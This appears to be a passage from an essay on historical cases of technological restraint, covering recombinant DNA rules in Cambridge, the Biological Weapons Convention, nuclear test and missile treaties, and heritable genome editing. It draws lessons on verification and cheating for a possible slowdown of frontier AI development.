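In 1976 residents of Cambridge learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt, which it later extended by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes the halt as covering all recombinant DNA work in the city. *Current Opinion* (1976), written at the time by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, reports that it covered only certain experiments, which is more likely to be right.

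A review board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, then recommended rules that the Cambridge City Council adopted in early 1977. The rules, which were stricter than the NIH's, banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and required each institution to write a safety manual and train its staff.

Local scientists lost ground at first. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow lab space at MIT, in New York or further away while their own was being built. The city's health commissioner conceded that many felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues elsewhere.

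Companies still came to Cambridge despite its rules. When Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, looked for an American site in 1980, its finance director preferred Cambridge to the neighbouring cities because "the battle […] has been fought" there. The council had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and Biogen worked with the city to restore them. The firm accepted inspections and health monitoring, but it did not want to reapply for its permit every year after spending millions of dollars on a building. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried nearby Somerville, which had no rules. It gave up when residents objected and the city seemed ready to ban the work, and by 1982 it had settled in Cambridge.

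Scheffler concludes that settled rules helped the biotechnology industry grow. One reason, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), is that a bank lending money for a factory wants to know whether the factory will still have its permits in ten years. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

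The rules may not have created Cambridge's biotechnology cluster. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT, and would have done so under any rules. California also built a large biotechnology industry, and some companies there moved specifically to avoid local restrictions. But the Cambridge record is good evidence that a six-month halt followed by clear rules need not drive away an industry whose experts already live nearby. British licensing of stem cell research supports the same conclusion.

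### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, only Russia has ever used this procedure, in 2022, to make a debunked accusation about Ukraine.

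When the Soviet Union signed the convention, it was starting a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it "by far the largest and most sophisticated such program ever undertaken". The programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued under the Russian government at least into the 1990s.

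The Soviet programme also grew more advanced. Before 1972, Soviet scientists had used traditional selection to breed hardier and more virulent germs, much as Americans had before 1969 (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress). Soviet laboratories later added genetic engineering, which Western biologists were handling very carefully. The Asilomar meeting could hardly have prevented this, because its organisers had kept military uses off the agenda.

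Outsiders had a strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials could not prove otherwise. The first detailed evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain. Zilinskas notes that even then, the defectors and other scientists who spoke out described only the part of the programme that was disguised as civilian work. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger part in strict secrecy.

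Biological weapons are hard to find because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and a laboratory can test a new strain without producing any signal that distant sensors could detect. It took an accident and an insider to expose the Soviet programme, and the insider came forward 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

The United States complied and lost little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons and generals had never much liked biological weapons, which act slowly and can infect the army that uses them. The case is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a country gives up something valuable and its rival cheats.

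The lack of inspections also harmed the side that complied. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped but could not prove it convincingly, so Soviet officials could tell themselves they were only keeping up.

### Nuclear tests and missiles

The first attempt to limit nuclear testing was a voluntary moratorium, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in November 1958 without a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it didn't do so. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 and exploded dozens of devices within about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. The moratorium stopped tests for almost three years, but weapons designers kept working and had plenty to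 test when it ended. Anthropic's pause in pretraining has the same weakness.

The 1963 treaty was more durable. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easiest to detect. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, and from October 1963 American satellites monitored space for explosions. Underground tests were harder to identify because the seismometers of the time could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

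After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, both superpowers moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests than it had before. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its main aims, but hardly slowed the improvement of weapons. France and China did not sign. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, so an agreement among the leading nuclear powers did not stop other countries from advancing.

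Better seismology made stricter limits on nuclear testing possible. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1996 negotiators completed a ban on all nuclear tests, with a worldwide network of sensors to monitor it. The ban has never entered into force, but the obstacle is now more political than technical. This history is an argument for developing ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement before anyone is ready to sign one.

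In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting missiles. One capped the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, allowed each country only a small defence against incoming missiles. Each side used its own satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide what those satellites were counting.

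The limit on launchers did not cover warheads. The United States put three warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, for a total of 1,650. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles. Engineers improved what the other side could not easily count, so both arsenals became more accurate and much more destructive within the limits.

The limits on missile defence lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet Union broke them by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take it down. The limits were easier to accept because the defences of the time worked badly and an attacker could overwhelm them cheaply. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of opening it.

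Neither superpower fell behind by keeping to these agreements. Each had more than a thousand launchers, so hiding ten more would have gained either side almost nothing, and there would have been time to detect a larger build-up by satellite.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Countries resisted it long before the technique was practical. Cook-Deegan describes three approaches from the 1980s and 1990s. German law made such editing a crime, and Britain's licensing authority could not permit it. The American committee that reviewed gene therapy said it would "not at present entertain" such proposals, which left it free to consider a good enough case later.

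No worldwide treaty bans the genetic modification of people. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) treats the practice as a striking example of restraint, because countries have barely pursued it even though it might make them more competitive, and they have held back without any explicit agreement.

The norm failed publicly once, in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. By then laboratories around the world had cheap and fairly precise editing tools. No regulator had caught him. Journalists found records of his trial, and he publicised the births himself, apparently expecting praise.

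Scientists condemned He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment almost unanimously. A third edited child had been born by the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. China later made such experiments a specific criminal offence. Some leading researchers called for a formal international moratorium, while others thought existing laws and professional norms were enough. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 apparently did not carry them out, and no other births have been confirmed.

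China punished its own scientist for work it might have presented as a national first. It did so without a treaty, which is encouraging, but it gave up little. Couples who risk passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and doctors already had simpler ways to protect a child from a father's HIV. The norm against gene-edited babies will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe and parents are willing to pay for it. By late 2025, at least two American start-ups had announced research toward this.

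### The cases compared

| Case | What was limited | Who could gain by cheating | How breaches came to light | How long development was held back | Did those who complied lose ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | Two kinds of experiment, then unsafe methods | Scientists seeking credit, later companies | Rumours and a journalist | Seven months for the paused experiments; up to a few years for some human genes | Some laboratories did, but not the country |
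| Biological weapons, 1972 | All development and production | Armed forces | An accident after 7 years, a defector after 17 | Not at all in the Soviet Union; permanently in the United States | Very little |
| Nuclear test ban, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | The nuclear powers that signed | Debris, seismometers and satellites could reveal them | Atmospheric tests by the signatories ended; weapons kept improving | No |
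| Missile limits, 1972 | Launchers and missile defences | The two superpowers | Satellites | Five years for launchers, 30 for defences; warheads multiplied | No |
| Heritable genome editing | Births from edited embryos | Individual scientists and clinics | Journalists and the scientist's own publicity | Decades, with three known births | No |

### Famous cases are not a fair sample

These cases are famous partly because of a conference, a treaty or a scandal. A fair test of restraint would also include technologies that people tried and failed to hold back, and forgotten ones that were never built.

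Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, that states and companies have abandoned or delayed a surprising number of technologies that had looked inevitable. They include most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. Katja Grace's shorter list includes human cloning, nuclear energy and some medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year.

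Such lists show that restraint happens, but not how often attempts at it succeed. The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, says in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* that it collects cases in which someone held back. Nobody has counted how many such choices people have faced in total. Even if all 160 of Maas's cases are genuine, people showed restraint 80 per cent of the time if they faced 200 such choices, but only 4 per cent of the time if they faced 4,000.

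People may also underestimate how common restraint is. Maas points out that a broken treaty is memorable, while a weapon that was planned but never built leaves little trace.

It is harder to establish why people held back. Maas suggests that early electric cars declined partly because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. People don't need restraint to pass up a technology that is expensive or doesn't work. AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by looking for technologies that people had large incentives to pursue. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would be worth trillions of dollars a year by the middle of the century. But most of that benefit would be spread across the world, and no company could charge for it. AI companies can charge for nearly everything they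 build, so geoengineering is a weak precedent for AI.

### Conditions that helped

Low demand explains much of the restraint in these cases. The United States gave up biological weapons it didn't want, both superpowers limited defences that didn't work, and most parents had no use for embryo editing. The insulin race is the closest of these cases to commercial competition, and its researchers looked for ways round the rules almost at once.

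The nuclear agreements lasted because each side could check the other's compliance. Negotiators banned the tests they could detect and counted the launchers that satellites could photograph. The Biological Weapons Convention banned all biological weapons but included no system for checking compliance. A narrow limit that rivals can check may therefore restrain them more than a complete ban that they can't.

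But narrow limits push developers toward methods the limits don't cover. Genentech switched to synthetic genes, bomb designers moved their tests underground, and missile engineers added warheads to each missile. This is acceptable when the new method is safer, as synthetic insulin genes were, or when the limit is useful anyway, as the test ban was in ending most radioactive fallout. If the aim was to slow the technology, the limit has failed.

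Restraint also requires someone with the power to punish a breach. The NIH could withdraw grants, and a Chinese court could imprison a scientist. Between the superpowers, the main penalty was that the other side would stop complying too. This was a serious threat under missile agreements because both sides wanted to avoid an expensive build-up. It did not deter breaches of the ban on biological weapons, because the Soviet Union wanted to continue its program and the United States did not want to restart its own.

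### How well the comparison fits AI

The biggest difference between Asilomar and AI is money. Berg doubted that an Asilomar meeting would work for later controversies, because many of them involve economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement. There was already some commercial interest in gene cloning in November 1974, when Stanford applied for a patent on it in the middle of the moratorium. But no company was yet selling a product, whereas by late 2026 AI companies had enormous revenue and investors expecting more. A seven-month pause would have been far more expensive for them than it was for a few university laboratories.

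Maas identifies features that have helped countries hold back alone, including a long and uncertain path to the finished technology with nothing profitable to sell on the way, and control by a single institution. AI mostly lacks both, because companies earn money from each new model, which helps pay for the next one, and several companies could continue if one stopped.

Only a few companies in the United States and China can train a frontier AI model, so they may be easier to bring together than the biologists of 1974, who worked in many universities and countries. But the companies have no common funder. The NIH could discipline scientists because it paid for most of their work, and it could not discipline Genentech this way. For AI, the closest equivalent to the NIH's funding is the supply of chips. A government that controlled chip sales could cut off a company that broke the rules, but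 only if the company could not buy smuggled chips or rent chips abroad.

Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, and satellites can photograph them as they once photographed missile silos. A silo has only one purpose, but satellite photographs can't show whether a data centre trains models or serves customers, just as they can't show whether a vaccine factory also makes weapons. The MIRI draft therefore relies on inspectors inside the buildings.

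Counting chips also leaves developers free to improve everything else. A limit on training compute would encourage better training methods, much as the limit on launchers encouraged extra warheads, and a cap on perplexity would encourage reinforcement learning. The extra warheads made missile arsenals more destructive, so AI negotiators would need to expect similar shifts and revise the limits often.

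Violations of AI rules would also be harder to reverse. The San Francisco team destroyed its bacteria, and the Soviet Union dismantled its radar. But a developer can't recall a stolen model, and the thief needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. Stolen bomb designs are little use without uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Rules for AI therefore have to take effect before a dangerous model exists or be combined with very good security, because catching a violation afterwards may not undo it.

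The speed of detection also matters. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was working, and even a long dispute over it did not change the nuclear balance. The American lead in AI is only about six months, so an inspection system that took a year to find a secret training run would be too slow to protect a country that had held back. If a hidden project could start recursive self-improvement, even a small violation might be decisive, which was never true of ten extra missiles. A short slowdown needs less protection because a country that cheats has less time to get ahead.

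AI has one advantage over the Soviet case. The people who do the work are best placed to expose cheating, and more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Californian law protects those who report dangers, whereas Pasechnik had to flee the Soviet Union. A Chinese engineer who knew about a secret project might face a choice closer to Pasechnik's, so an agreement that relied mainly on insiders would expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating.
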